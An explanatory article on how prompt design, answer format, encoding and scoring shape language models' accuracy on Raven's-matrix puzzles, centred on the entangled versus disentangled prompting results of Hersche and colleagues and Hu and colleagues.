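# How prompting techniques add structure to language model reasoning: entangled prompts, disentangled prompts and self-consistency

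## Background: prompts, inductive bias and Raven's matrices

A prompting technique is a way of putting a problem to a language model. It covers the wording of the question, whether the model gets the problem whole or in parts, how many times it answers, and how those answers are combined into a final one. In *Towards Learning to Reason*, Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) gave 500 pattern puzzles to GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI. Its accuracy ranged from 56.0% to 93.2% depending on the technique. The better techniques used some of what the researchers already knew about the puzzles, such as that the shape, size and colour of the figures follow separate rules, so part of the credit for the higher score belongs to the researchers.

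### How a prompt becomes an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numerals and punctuation marks. The prompt is the input text. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one token and adds it to the end of the text. This repeats with the longer text until an end marker is picked or the output reaches a length limit. The software can pick the most likely token each time, but it usually draws one at random according to the model's probabilities, which is called *sampling*. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore produce different answers.

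Temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and at temperature $T$ the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Raising it to 2 reduces the top token's probability to 47%. At temperatures near zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, gives the permitted range as 0 to 2 and states that even a fixed random seed does not guarantee identical outputs. Hersche and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for GPT-4 and 0.4 for Llama-3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, when they asked a model the same question several times and took a majority vote.

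A query is one call to a model, with one prompt and one output. Techniques differ in how many queries they use for each puzzle. Asking about three attributes separately takes three queries, and asking each of those questions seven times takes 21. OpenAI lets programmers request up to 128 outputs for one prompt in a single message, but a request for seven outputs still counts as seven queries, and OpenAI bills for the text of all seven.

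The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes its answer: the wording of the prompt, the splitting of the task, repeated sampling, the selection of a final answer, and any memory or tools. Some of it is text and some is ordinary code. For example, in most of the runs by Hersche and colleagues, the prompt did not include the answer choices. The model produced values for the missing panel, and a short program looked for the choice that matched most of them.

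Some parts of a 2024 scaffold don't fit a 2026 model. OpenAI notes that support for settings such as temperature varies, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* carries over a restriction on sampling settings from an earlier Claude model and describes five levels of "effort" for controlling how much the model thinks. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a software package for calling models from many companies, a request to Fable 5.1 with any temperature other than the default returns an error. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for the version of GPT-4 used in the 2024 experiments, so the GPT-4 scores are best read as a record of a past model. The Llama-3 half of the study is easier to rerun, because the researchers downloaded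 that model and ran it on their own machines.

### Inductive bias

Examples alone never settle what comes next. Take two finished rows of numbers and one unfinished row:

- 1, 2, 3
- 2, 4, 6
- 4, 5, ?

One rule that fits both finished rows is that the numbers go up in equal steps, which gives 6 for the missing number. Another is that the third number is the sum of the other two, which gives 9. Because both rules fit the finished rows, a solver has to rely on something else to choose between them, such as a preference for the simpler rule or a belief about which rules puzzle-makers like to use.

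Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, called this extra ingredient "bias". Gordon and desJardins, in a later survey, quote his definition as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli later called it *inductive* bias, because it guides the leap from a few examples to a general concept, and the longer name is now the usual one. The term does not imply prejudice or error. A system without any inductive bias could memorise its examples but would have no basis for choosing 6 over 9 or 112.

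Language models have biases of their own, which come from training. In *In-Context Analogical Reasoning with Pre-Trained Language Models*, Hu, Storks and colleagues (2023) tested a later variant of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on puzzles of the kind described below, but removed the two finished rows so that the model had no examples to generalise from. On the simplest puzzles, it still chose the right answer from eight options 36.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for blind guessing. With the finished rows restored, it was right 77.2% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model had a useful prior for such problems before it saw any of them. This is plausible, since someone who sees only "6, 6" will guess 6 and often be right.

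A prompt can add to these preferences. The crude way is to write the rule above the rows, such as "the third number is the sum of the other two", which removes the ambiguity. A subtler way is to arrange the material so that it excludes some patterns. Giving the model the sizes in one prompt and the colours in another rules out any pattern in which colour depends on size, without an explicit instruction.

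Calling this an inductive bias stretches the term a little, because Mitchell was writing about systems that learn, and a language model's weights stay fixed while it answers. But a model that completes the third row of a matrix from the first two is generalising from examples, and anything in the prompt that favours one continuation over another acts as a bias in Mitchell's sense.

Assumptions of this sort are easy to miss, mostly because they are outside the model. Hersche and colleagues compared the language models with ARLC, a small program built for such puzzles. Every rule ARLC can learn adds some panels together and subtracts others. This is a strong bias, and a reader of the paper can find it in the equation that defines the program. The assumptions behind the GPT-4 result are instead in the experimenters' text and code. The paper's main comparison lists that result as "GPT-4", 93.2%,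 on its own line among the rival systems. The caption explains that the figure belongs to the best prompting technique, but people tend to repeat a number without its caption.

Hu and colleagues are similarly uneven in how they treat inductive bias. They point out that the specialised vision systems in their comparison had task-specific inductive biases built into their architecture and were trained on thousands of examples, while the language models they used had no training on the task. Only in the limitations section do they address the objection that splitting a puzzle by attribute may help with the reasoning itself. They write that the split assumes the attributes are independent, which nobody could infer from a single puzzle. They reply that shape, size and colour are very ordinary things to separate, and that the gains from separating them were not always large. Both points are fair,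 but the assumption still comes from the researchers rather than the model.

The claim that a prompt contains a "hidden" bias is an interpretation. The amount of structure in a prompt has no unit, and none of these experiments measured it. Researchers can remove a component of the scaffold and see how far the score falls, which shows how much the component helped one model on one set of puzzles. The fall does not show whether the component supplied knowledge that the model lacked or only made existing knowledge easier to use. Hersche and colleagues print their prompts and describe one of their techniques as "a more guided approach", so any bias is hidden only from readers who see the score but not the method.

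### Raven's matrices and I-RAVEN

The British psychologist John C. Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938 as a test of reasoning that needs no reading or writing. In the form relevant to the language-model experiments, each puzzle is a grid of three rows and three columns with the bottom-right panel missing. Every row follows the same rules. The test-taker works them out from the two complete rows, applies them to the third and picks the missing panel from a list.

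Researchers now generate such puzzles by computer. RAVEN, a large collection released in 2019, produced its wrong answers in a way that left statistical patterns, so systems trained on the collection could reach artificially high scores. If every wrong answer were a small variation on the right one, for example, a solver could pick the most typical-looking choice without looking at the grid. I-RAVEN (Impartial-RAVEN) followed in 2021 with more varied wrong answers, meant to prevent such shortcuts.

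Hersche and colleagues used only the I-RAVEN puzzles that have a single figure in each panel. Each figure has a shape, a size and a colour, which is a shade of grey. Each of these three attributes is a whole number in the data and follows one of four rules.

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The value stays the same | 6, 6, 6 |
| Progression | The value rises or falls by 1 or 2 at each step | 3, 4, 5 |
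| Arithmetic | The third value is the sum or the difference of the other two | 8, 2, 6 |
| Distribute three | The same three values appear in every row, in a different order | 3, 6, 4, then 4, 3, 6, then 6, 4, 3 |

In these puzzles, the arithmetic rule applies to size and colour but never to shape, so a solver who knows this can discard one of the four rules for every row of shapes.

One puzzle from Hersche and colleagues shows how the rules combine. Shape is constant within each row, and the last row begins 6, 6, so the missing shape is 6. Size is also constant within each row. The first two rows are 6, 6, 6 and 4, 4, 4, and the last begins 2, 2, so the missing size is 2. The colours are 8, 2, 6 in the top row and 1, 0, 1 in the middle row. Both rows fit subtraction, and the last row begins 8, 7, so the missing colour is 1. The correct answer among the eight choices is therefore the panel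 with shape 6, size 2 and colour 1. GPT-4 got the colour wrong, and arithmetic was generally the weak point of both language models.

Testing only single-figure puzzles leaves out I-RAVEN's grids of several figures, which were harder for GPT-3. Hu and colleagues found that it scored 80.8% on I-RAVEN's single figures, but 56.4% and 56.6% on two sizes of grid. A high score on single figures is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on the rest of I-RAVEN. Hersche and colleagues argue that single-figure puzzles are more demanding for language models, although they look simpler. They cite GPT-3's scores of 77.2% on single figures and 78.0% and 86.4% on the grids, and add that the model could do well on the grids from the last row alone. But Hu and colleagues measured those scores on the older RAVEN, before its wrong answers were repaired.

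### The assumption of perfect perception

In these experiments, the researchers gave the language models numbers instead of the drawings that people see in Raven's test. They took the true attribute values from the dataset's own files and wrote them into the prompt, which amounts to assuming a flawless visual system in front of the model. Hersche and colleagues call it an "oracle". The researchers did this partly because models that can process images had done consistently worse at such puzzles when they received the pictures directly. They also wanted to separate reasoning from perception. Solving a matrix takes perception, to establish what is in each panel, and reasoning, to find the rules, so a wrong answer to a drawing could come from either. With the correct values in the prompt, an error has to come from the reasoning or the handling of the text.

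A list of correct values also supplies substantial structure. Whoever designed it decided that shape, size and colour matter, put the shades of grey on a numerical scale so that "colour 8 minus colour 2" has a meaning, and left other features out. For example, the figures in RAVEN are rotated by varying amounts, which has no bearing on the answer. Hu and colleagues omitted rotation from their prompts to keep them short, then tested the effect of including it. With all attributes in one prompt, GPT-3's accuracy on single figures fell from 77.2% to 76.0% with the dataset's own rotation values, which mostly stay constant along a row, and to 72.6% with random ones. Omitting rotation therefore raised accuracy by a modest 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points, but a drawing contains many more irrelevant features.

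Hu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect perception is a limitation, but they consider it mild in this setting because computer vision systems can already identify such simple figures fairly accurately. That is a reasonable reply to the question of whether a machine could solve the puzzles from start to finish, but a weaker one for comparisons with people. The 95.6% human score they quote for single-figure puzzles comes from volunteers who had some training on the task, then worked from the drawings and had to notice for themselves that rotation was irrelevant.

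## How the problem is written down and how the answer is asked for

Once researchers have decided to describe a puzzle by shape, size and colour, they still have to choose symbols for them. A dark grey hexagon can go into a prompt as a drawing made of keyboard characters, as three words or as three numbers. Hu and colleagues tried all of these on the single-figure puzzles of the older RAVEN collection, and the choice strongly affected the score.

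### Pictures, words and numbers

The character pictures represented each figure as a block of text. The block's pattern showed the figure's shape, its height and width showed the size, and its characters showed the colour. No model got above 28.2% with this encoding, a little over twice the rate of blind guessing. When Hu and colleagues instead gave each attribute value a random word from a large body of text, the best accuracy was 51.8%. GPT-3 reached the 77.2% mentioned earlier when the attributes were written as numbers. Shape was the count of sides, size was a decimal for the diameter, and colour was a number that depended on the darkness of the grey.

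A random word preserves only whether a value is the same as another value. That is enough for two of the four rules. A row that reads "lamp, lamp, lamp" is constant, and a solver can recognise distribute three because the same three words appear in every row. But if the progression 3, 4, 5 becomes "lamp, river, cord", the words don't show that river lies between lamp and cord, so a later row that begins "river, cord" gives little hint of what follows. Arithmetic is even harder, because words can't be added or subtracted. Numerals restore the order of the values, the distances between them and a zero point, so the model can use whatever it learned about counting and adding from its training text.

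The character pictures contain some of this order, because a larger figure takes up more lines. But the model has to recover this order from the layout of many tokens before it can look for a rule, and the low score suggests that it mostly failed to.

A model also has to have learned enough about numerals to benefit from them. Hu and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the values that training sets. The advantage of numbers over random words grew with model size, to more than 20 percentage points in the larger models.

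Encoding still matters for much newer models. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. Its designers used Gemini, GPT and Claude Opus models and compared nine ways of writing a grid as text. They chose comma-separated digits and found that a poor encoding reduced performance by roughly 10%. Compact notations, such as listing only the coordinates of the filled cells, did substantially worse. The designers attributed this to the difficulty models have in producing them.

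*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on puzzles about loops, bridges and connected paths. The best model, GPT-5 mini, solved 24% of the hard ones. Accuracy rose in most puzzle families when every row of the grid took the same number of tokens. On hard bridge puzzles, a tool that listed the remaining constraints in structured form raised accuracy by 10%, while a tool that redrew the current grid in characters lowered it. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is extracting the constraints from a spatial layout, more than reasoning about them. The gap between character pictures and numbers in the GPT-3 experiment is consistent with this.

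### Picking a panel or producing the values

Hu and colleagues never asked GPT-3 to write an answer. Their software put each of the eight candidates into the empty place in turn and kept the one that made the whole text most probable according to the model:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \frac{1}{|L(y)|} \log \Pr\big(L(y)\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the list of candidates, $L(y)$ is the text of the puzzle with candidate $y$ filled in, and $|L(y)|$ is its length in tokens. Dividing by the length stops a candidate from losing merely because it takes more tokens to write.

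This method needs the model's token probabilities. By 2024, users could no longer access that version of GPT-3, and Hersche and colleagues report that they could not get the probabilities they needed from its successors. They had to work from the text a model generated instead, which meant deciding what to ask it for.

In *discriminative prompting*, the model sees the matrix and the eight candidates and returns the number of one candidate. In *predictive prompting*, the method already described, the model writes the missing values without seeing the candidates, and a program matches them to the candidates. The accuracies below are for prompts that contain all three attributes.

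| | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 56.0% | 22.8% |
| Predictive | 74.8% | 79.0% |

Asking the models to write the values instead of picking a panel raised GPT-4's score by 18.8 points and Llama-3's by 56.2 points. It also reversed their order. GPT-4 led by 33 points in the discriminative format, where the models picked a panel, but Llama-3 led by 4 when they wrote the values. The 4-point lead is only 21 puzzles out of 500, so it may not mean much, but a researcher who tried only the discriminative format would have concluded that Llama-3 could barely do the task.

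Hersche and colleagues acknowledge that producing the answer may look harder than recognising it. They argue that predictive prompting improves results because it pushes the model towards the way people usually solve such puzzles, which is to work out the rules, construct a solution and only then look for it among the choices. They add that the model cannot hallucinate during the final selection because it takes no part in it.

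Predictive prompting both removes the candidates from the prompt and has a program do the comparison. The experiment has no version in which the model writes the values first and then picks a panel itself, so how much each change contributed to the gain is unknown. Llama-3's results suggest that finding the rules was not its main problem, since it could usually produce the right values when no list was present. Its score of 22.8% probably reflects trouble reading eight more panels, comparing them and returning the right label.

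On many other benchmarks, answer choices make the test easier. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. On hard mathematics problems, a model scored much higher on multiple choice than on written answers.

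Three differences may explain why I-RAVEN gives the opposite result. Its wrong answers contain no shortcuts, so the candidate list gives the model more to read but little help. Its answers are short numerals that a program can compare exactly, whereas Chandak and colleagues had to use a second language model to judge whether a free-form answer meant the same as the correct one. Predictive prompting on I-RAVEN is also not fully open-ended, because the model is still given the candidate list at the end.

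### How the list can rescue a wrong prediction

If $\hat{v}_a$ is the value the model predicts for attribute $a$, and $y_a$ is the value of that attribute in candidate $y$, the matching program picks

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \sum_{a} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{v}_a = y_a\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The prediction does not have to be right in every attribute to win.

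Take the puzzle from the previous section, whose answer is shape 6, size 2 and colour 1. The colours in the last row begin 8, 7. Suppose that a model simply copies the 7, and so predicts shape 6, size 2 and colour 7. With a made-up list of four candidates, the count would be:

| Candidate | Shape | Size | Colour | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
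| D | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The program correctly picks A, although the model missed the subtraction rule. Puzzle accuracy can therefore be higher than the share of puzzles in which the model got all three values right.

A wrong colour is more likely to lead to a wrong answer with I-RAVEN's lists than with this one. In a sample prompt from Hersche and colleagues, four of the eight candidates have shape 7 and four have shape 6. If size and colour split the same way, the eight candidates are all the combinations of two shapes, two sizes and two colours. Candidate A then has a twin with the same shape and size but the other colour. If the model predicts a colour that neither has, both get two matches. The paper gives no rule for breaking ties, and choosing at random would get half of these puzzles right. If the model predicts the twin's colour, the twin gets three matches and the answer is wrong.

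The matching step probably turned a fair number of partly wrong predictions into correct answers. Hersche and colleagues count 68 wrong attribute values for GPT-4 in their error analysis, but at its best score of 93.2% it failed only 34 of the 500 puzzles. For Llama-3 they count 142 wrong values, against about 75 failed puzzles. Assuming that the counts describe the same runs, the failed puzzles would have averaged about two errors each if every puzzle with an error had failed. That is unlikely, because most of the errors came from the arithmetic rule, which would have had to govern both size and colour in nearly all of those puzzles.

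### Wording, format and scoring

Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Hersche and colleagues found that adding "Only return the missing number" slightly improved GPT-4's accuracy but reduced Llama-3's, so they wrote a separate prompt for each model. They do not report the size of either effect. Their comparison is therefore between two model-prompt pairs, with each prompt tuned using that model's results.

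Older models could be far more sensitive than this. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering of prompts across 53 tasks. In one example, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The gap between the best and worst format reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, Meta's 2023 model. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model from the same period, the median gap was 6.4 points. How well a format worked on one model only weakly predicted how well it worked on another, which fits what Hersche and colleagues found with their prefix.

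Part of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the same tasks in two ways. For conventional scoring, they compared the probabilities of the answer options or looked for an answer in a fixed form. For the alternative, they had another language model read the response and decide whether it matched the correct answer. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely a product of rigid scoring.

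This objection applies directly to the 2023 results, because Sclar and colleagues scored by option probabilities and by whether the start of the answer matched exactly. It may also apply to the GPT-3 scores for pictures, words and numbers, which depend on candidate probabilities.

But an average can stay steady while results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers, and only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. They treat this as evidence of stability, but it means that the template decided whether the model was right on more than a quarter of the sampled questions, and that these differences tended to cancel out in the total.

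*JudgeSense* (2026) also reports that rewording the judging prompt changes a judge model's verdicts by more than random variation does, especially when the prompt asks for a rating instead of a choice. Giving the judge the correct answer makes its grading much more accurate. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with the true grades on mathematics problems, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. Hua and colleagues supplied the correct answer, so their judge had the easier task.

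More recent work confirms that scoring alone can change results. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) used fixed outputs from models that process images and text, and changed only the rule for answers that the grading program could not read. Accuracy changed by up to 22 points, but not at all for the three models that always returned a clean letter. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found a smaller effect on coloured-grid puzzles. Accepting correct grids in a format the prompt had not requested made little difference to most results, but it raised one score for Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2% to 72.5%.

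Some sensitivity remains that is hard to attribute to grading. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or extra spaces, and asked for a single-letter answer. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3 points. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They also ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of the changes.

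Reasoning models that think at length seem to be less sensitive to changes in the prompt, at least in its instructions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts: a plain one, one with detailed advice on method, and one that told the model to respond with only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, respectively. Scores this high leave little room for a prompt to help. A small model that scored about 57% also showed no significant difference between prompts, but its results were too noisy to rule out a modest one.

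The instruction to return only a letter resembles the prefix that helped GPT-4 and hurt Llama-3, but it restricts a reasoning model less, because the model can still work through the question before its visible answer. For the 2024 models, such an instruction could have worked by making the output easier for the matching program to read, or by discouraging the model from writing out steps. A count of unreadable answers would help distinguish these explanations, but Hersche and colleagues don't give one.

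## Entangled and disentangled prompting

The predictive prompts compared so far gave the model a puzzle's shapes, sizes and colours together, which Hersche and colleagues call *entangled prompting*. In *disentangled prompting*, which they adopted from Hu and colleagues, the model gets a separate prompt for each attribute, and a program combines the answers. This takes three queries per puzzle instead of one, and it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 74.8% to 91.4%.

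### One puzzle in both forms

In an entangled prompt from the appendix of the 2024 paper, each panel is written as a bracket containing its shape, size and colour, in that order.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | (3, 0.5, 50) | (6, 0.5, 50) | (4, 0.5, 50) |
| Middle row | (4, 0.3, 10) | (3, 0.3, 10) | (6, 0.3, 10) |
| Last row | (6, 0.1, 70) | (4, 0.1, 70) | ? |

The prompt stops just after the opening bracket of the last panel, and the model fills in the three numbers. To make the attributes easier to tell apart, the researchers multiplied every size by 0.1 and every colour by 10. A figure with size 5 and colour 5 therefore appears with the numbers 0.5 and 50.

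A solver has to follow each position in the brackets separately. The shapes are 3, 6, 4 in the top row and 4, 3, 6 in the middle row, so the rule is "distribute three" and the last row is missing a 3. The sizes and colours stay the same along each row. The missing panel is therefore (3, 0.1, 70).

In disentangled form, the same puzzle becomes three short number problems.

| Prompt | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Answer |
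|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3, 6, 4 | 4, 3, 6 | 6, 4, ? | 3 |
| Size | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, ? | 1 |
| Colour | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, ? | 7 |

In the paper, each disentangled prompt contains a single rule and uses plain whole numbers, without the brackets and scaling of the entangled prompts. Because the two forms differ in notation as well as in how much each prompt contains, the gain is harder to explain.

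### What the split assumes

Let $s$, $d$ and $c$ be the shape, size and colour of the missing panel, and let $M$ be the whole matrix. A model that writes the three numbers one after another gives an entangled answer the probability

$$P(s, d, c \mid M) = P(s \mid M)\; P(d \mid M, s)\; P(c \mid M, s, d)$$

This equation assumes nothing about the puzzle. Each number can depend on everything in the matrix and on the numbers the model has already written. With disentangled prompts, the probability of the combined answer is

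$$P(s \mid M_s)\; P(d \mid M_d)\; P(c \mid M_c)$$

where $M_s$ contains only the shapes, $M_d$ only the sizes and $M_c$ only the colours. When the model answers the colour prompt, it sees neither the shapes and sizes in the matrix nor its own answers about the missing panel's shape and size. This loses nothing if each attribute follows its own rule, as it does in I-RAVEN.

The split also leaves fewer possibilities to consider. Shape can follow one of three rules, while size and colour can each follow one of four. A solver that tests every combination of rules has 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 to check, but one that takes the attributes separately has only 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 cases. With five attributes and four rules each, there would be 1,024 combinations but only 20 separate cases. These counts describe an idealised solver that tries out rules, and the experiments don't show that language models work this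 way. A solver given the entangled prompt could also manage with 11 checks if it recognised that the attributes were independent.

The example above shows why Hu and colleagues conceded that a solver can't learn this from one puzzle. In the example, all figures of size 5 have colour 5, those of size 3 have colour 1, and those of size 1 have colour 7. A solver could reasonably conclude that size determines colour and still get the right answer. Only someone who has seen many puzzles, or knows how the generator works, can rule out that explanation.

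Hu and colleagues reply that the attributes are ordinary and that the same kind of split could be useful in many other problems. This is a good defence of their choice of attributes, but a weaker defence of treating them as independent. People easily distinguish a fruit's colour from its size, but both change as the fruit ripens, so knowing one helps to predict the other. The split suits I-RAVEN because no rule in that dataset connects the attributes.

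### The effect on accuracy

Hersche and colleagues tested both forms on the same task of 500 puzzles, with one answer per prompt.

| Answer format | Model | Entangled | Disentangled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 91.4% | +16.6 |
| Predictive | Llama-3 70B | 79.0% | 83.2% | +4.2 |
| Discriminative | GPT-4 | 56.0% | 60.0% | +4.0 |
| Discriminative | Llama-3 70B | 22.8% | 22.4% | −0.4 |

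With predictive prompting, GPT-4 solved 83 more puzzles with disentangled prompts than with entangled ones, and Llama-3 solved 21 more. GPT-4's gain is far too large to be chance. Llama-3's is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors if the two runs count as independent samples. Llama-3 was 4.2 points ahead of GPT-4 with entangled prompts, but 8.2 points behind with disentangled ones.

Splitting the attributes helped much less when the models had to pick from a list. A disentangled discriminative prompt shows one attribute of the matrix and the same attribute of all eight candidates. In the earlier sample prompt, four of the eight candidates have the correct shape, so four labels are correct. The model returns a label, and the program looks up that label's value and compares that value with the candidates. The model therefore still has to match a value to a label, now three times.

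Llama-3 seems to have been very bad at this. Suppose again that the eight candidates are all the combinations of two shapes, two sizes and two colours. Blind guessing would then get each attribute right half the time and the whole puzzle right one time in eight. If errors were independent, Llama-3's 22.4% would correspond to about 61% per attribute, which is not much better than guessing. Splitting the matrix could do little to help a model that had so much trouble with the list.

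### Accuracy by rule

Hersche and colleagues also measured how often each model predicted the right value under each rule, averaged over the attributes, because puzzle accuracy doesn't show which rules became easier. All of these figures come from predictive runs that took a majority vote over seven answers per prompt.

| Rule | GPT-4, entangled | GPT-4, disentangled | Llama-3, entangled | Llama-3, disentangled |
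|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progression | 98.0% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Distribute three | 91.6% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 96.6% |
| Arithmetic | 27.1% | 73.6% | 31.0% | 45.0% |

Arithmetic accounts for most of GPT-4's improvement. If each attribute's possible rules are equally common, about 250 of the 1,500 missing values in 500 puzzles follow the arithmetic rule. The split would then have removed about 116 arithmetic errors and about 40 errors under all the other rules. By the same estimate, more than half of the puzzles would contain no arithmetic, which explains how GPT-4 could solve most puzzles with entangled prompts while getting nearly three quarters of the arithmetic values wrong.

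It's not obvious why arithmetic benefits so much, since the rule acts within one attribute and the solver needs the same numbers in both forms. Notation may be part of the reason. A row of colours such as 8, 2, 6 appears as 80, 20, 60 in the entangled prompt, and a row of sizes as 0.8, 0.2, 0.6. But progressions are scaled in the same way, and both models still got at least 97% of those right, so awkward notation alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 46.5 points. An entangled prompt with plain whole numbers would have shown how much the notation matters, but the ablation doesn't include one.

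Another possibility is that arithmetic takes more work. A solver can often continue a constant row or a progression from its first two numbers. For an arithmetic rule, it has to find an operation that fits both complete rows and then apply it to the third. If following several attributes at once weakens a model's reasoning, performance should drop most on the rule that needs the most reasoning.

With the split, Llama-3's accuracy on distribute three fell by 2.7 points, or about a dozen values on the estimate above. Hersche and colleagues don't discuss this fall. It is small next to the 14-point gain on arithmetic, but it shows that a simpler prompt is not always easier for a model. Even when the prompt contained only nine positions of a single attribute, Llama-3 got more than half of the arithmetic values wrong. The models no longer had to separate the attributes, but they still had to find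 the rule and calculate.

### Earlier results with smaller models

Hu and colleagues introduced the split with models that ranked complete candidates by probability. They wrote each candidate into three separate prompts and added up the scores:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \sum_{a} \frac{1}{|L_a(y)|} \log \Pr\big(L_a(y)\big)$$

Here $L_a(y)$ is the text for attribute $a$ with candidate $y$ filled in, and the other symbols are as before. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so apart from the correction for length, this multiplies three separate predictions. The sum also reflects how much probability the model assigns to each value, so a large difference in probability for shape can outweigh a small one for colour. The matching program in the 2024 study instead counts each attribute equally, regardless of the size of the difference.

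The accuracies below are for single-figure puzzles from the older RAVEN dataset. OPT is a family of open models that Meta released in 2022, and the number after each model's name is its parameter count.

| Model | Entangled | Disentangled | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 22.2% | 45.6% | 23.4 |
| OPT 1.3B | 47.2% | 72.0% | 24.8 |
| OPT 13B | 64.4% | 74.6% | 10.2 |
| OPT 30B | 68.0% | 76.2% | 8.2 |
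| GPT-3 175B | 77.2% | 80.0% | 2.8 |

The 1.3-billion-parameter model with the split did better than the 30-billion-parameter model without it. Hu and colleagues suggest that language models have a kind of limited working memory that grows with their size, so smaller models benefit more from having a task split into manageable parts. The 2024 results don't fit this pattern neatly, because GPT-4 gained four times as much as Llama-3 from a similar starting score.

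How much GPT-3 gained from splitting prompts depended on the puzzle. On I-RAVEN's single figures, it gained 5.6 points, from 80.8% to 86.4%. This small gain supports another part of Hu and colleagues' defence, that splitting does not always help much. On RAVEN puzzles with two figures side by side in each panel, GPT-3 scored 54.2% with everything in one prompt, 73.8% with a separate prompt for each figure, and 77.6% when those prompts were split further by attribute. GPT-3 gained more from splitting when a puzzle had more independent parts, and single figures have the fewest.

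### Knowledge or load

The split could improve accuracy by supplying the knowledge that the attributes are independent, or by reducing how much the model has to handle at once. An entangled prompt that also stated that each attribute follows its own rule could help distinguish these explanations, because it would supply the knowledge without reducing the load. The 2024 ablation has no such prompt, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

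Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3 on matrices of digits in which up to three rules applied at once. All the digits were in one prompt, and each rule governed one position in the panel. Among puzzles with the same total number of rules, GPT-3 did worse when more of the rules were different, so the difficulty came at least partly from having to follow different rules at once. Each additional distinct rule cut the odds of a correct answer to about a quarter, which would lower 90% accuracy, for example, to about 69%. The effect was smaller for people, whose odds fell to about 0.6 of their previous level.

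Combining tasks in one prompt can lower accuracy even when the tasks are clearly independent. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several of them unchanged into one prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points when answering ten GPQA-Diamond questions together, and most of the open models lost more. Accuracy held up on two sets of questions that needed little reasoning.

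The likely cause is that the models thought less about each question. In the open models, where Li and colleagues could measure this, the amount of reasoning per question followed an approximate power law:

$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{m}$$

$T(k)$ is the number of reasoning tokens that a model spends on one question when the prompt contains $k$ questions. The median value of $m$ was −0.54, which means that a model spends about 55% of its usual reasoning tokens on a question in a group of three and 29% in a group of ten. Easy and hard questions lost about the same share, but the ones that normally needed long reasoning were much more likely to be answered incorrectly.

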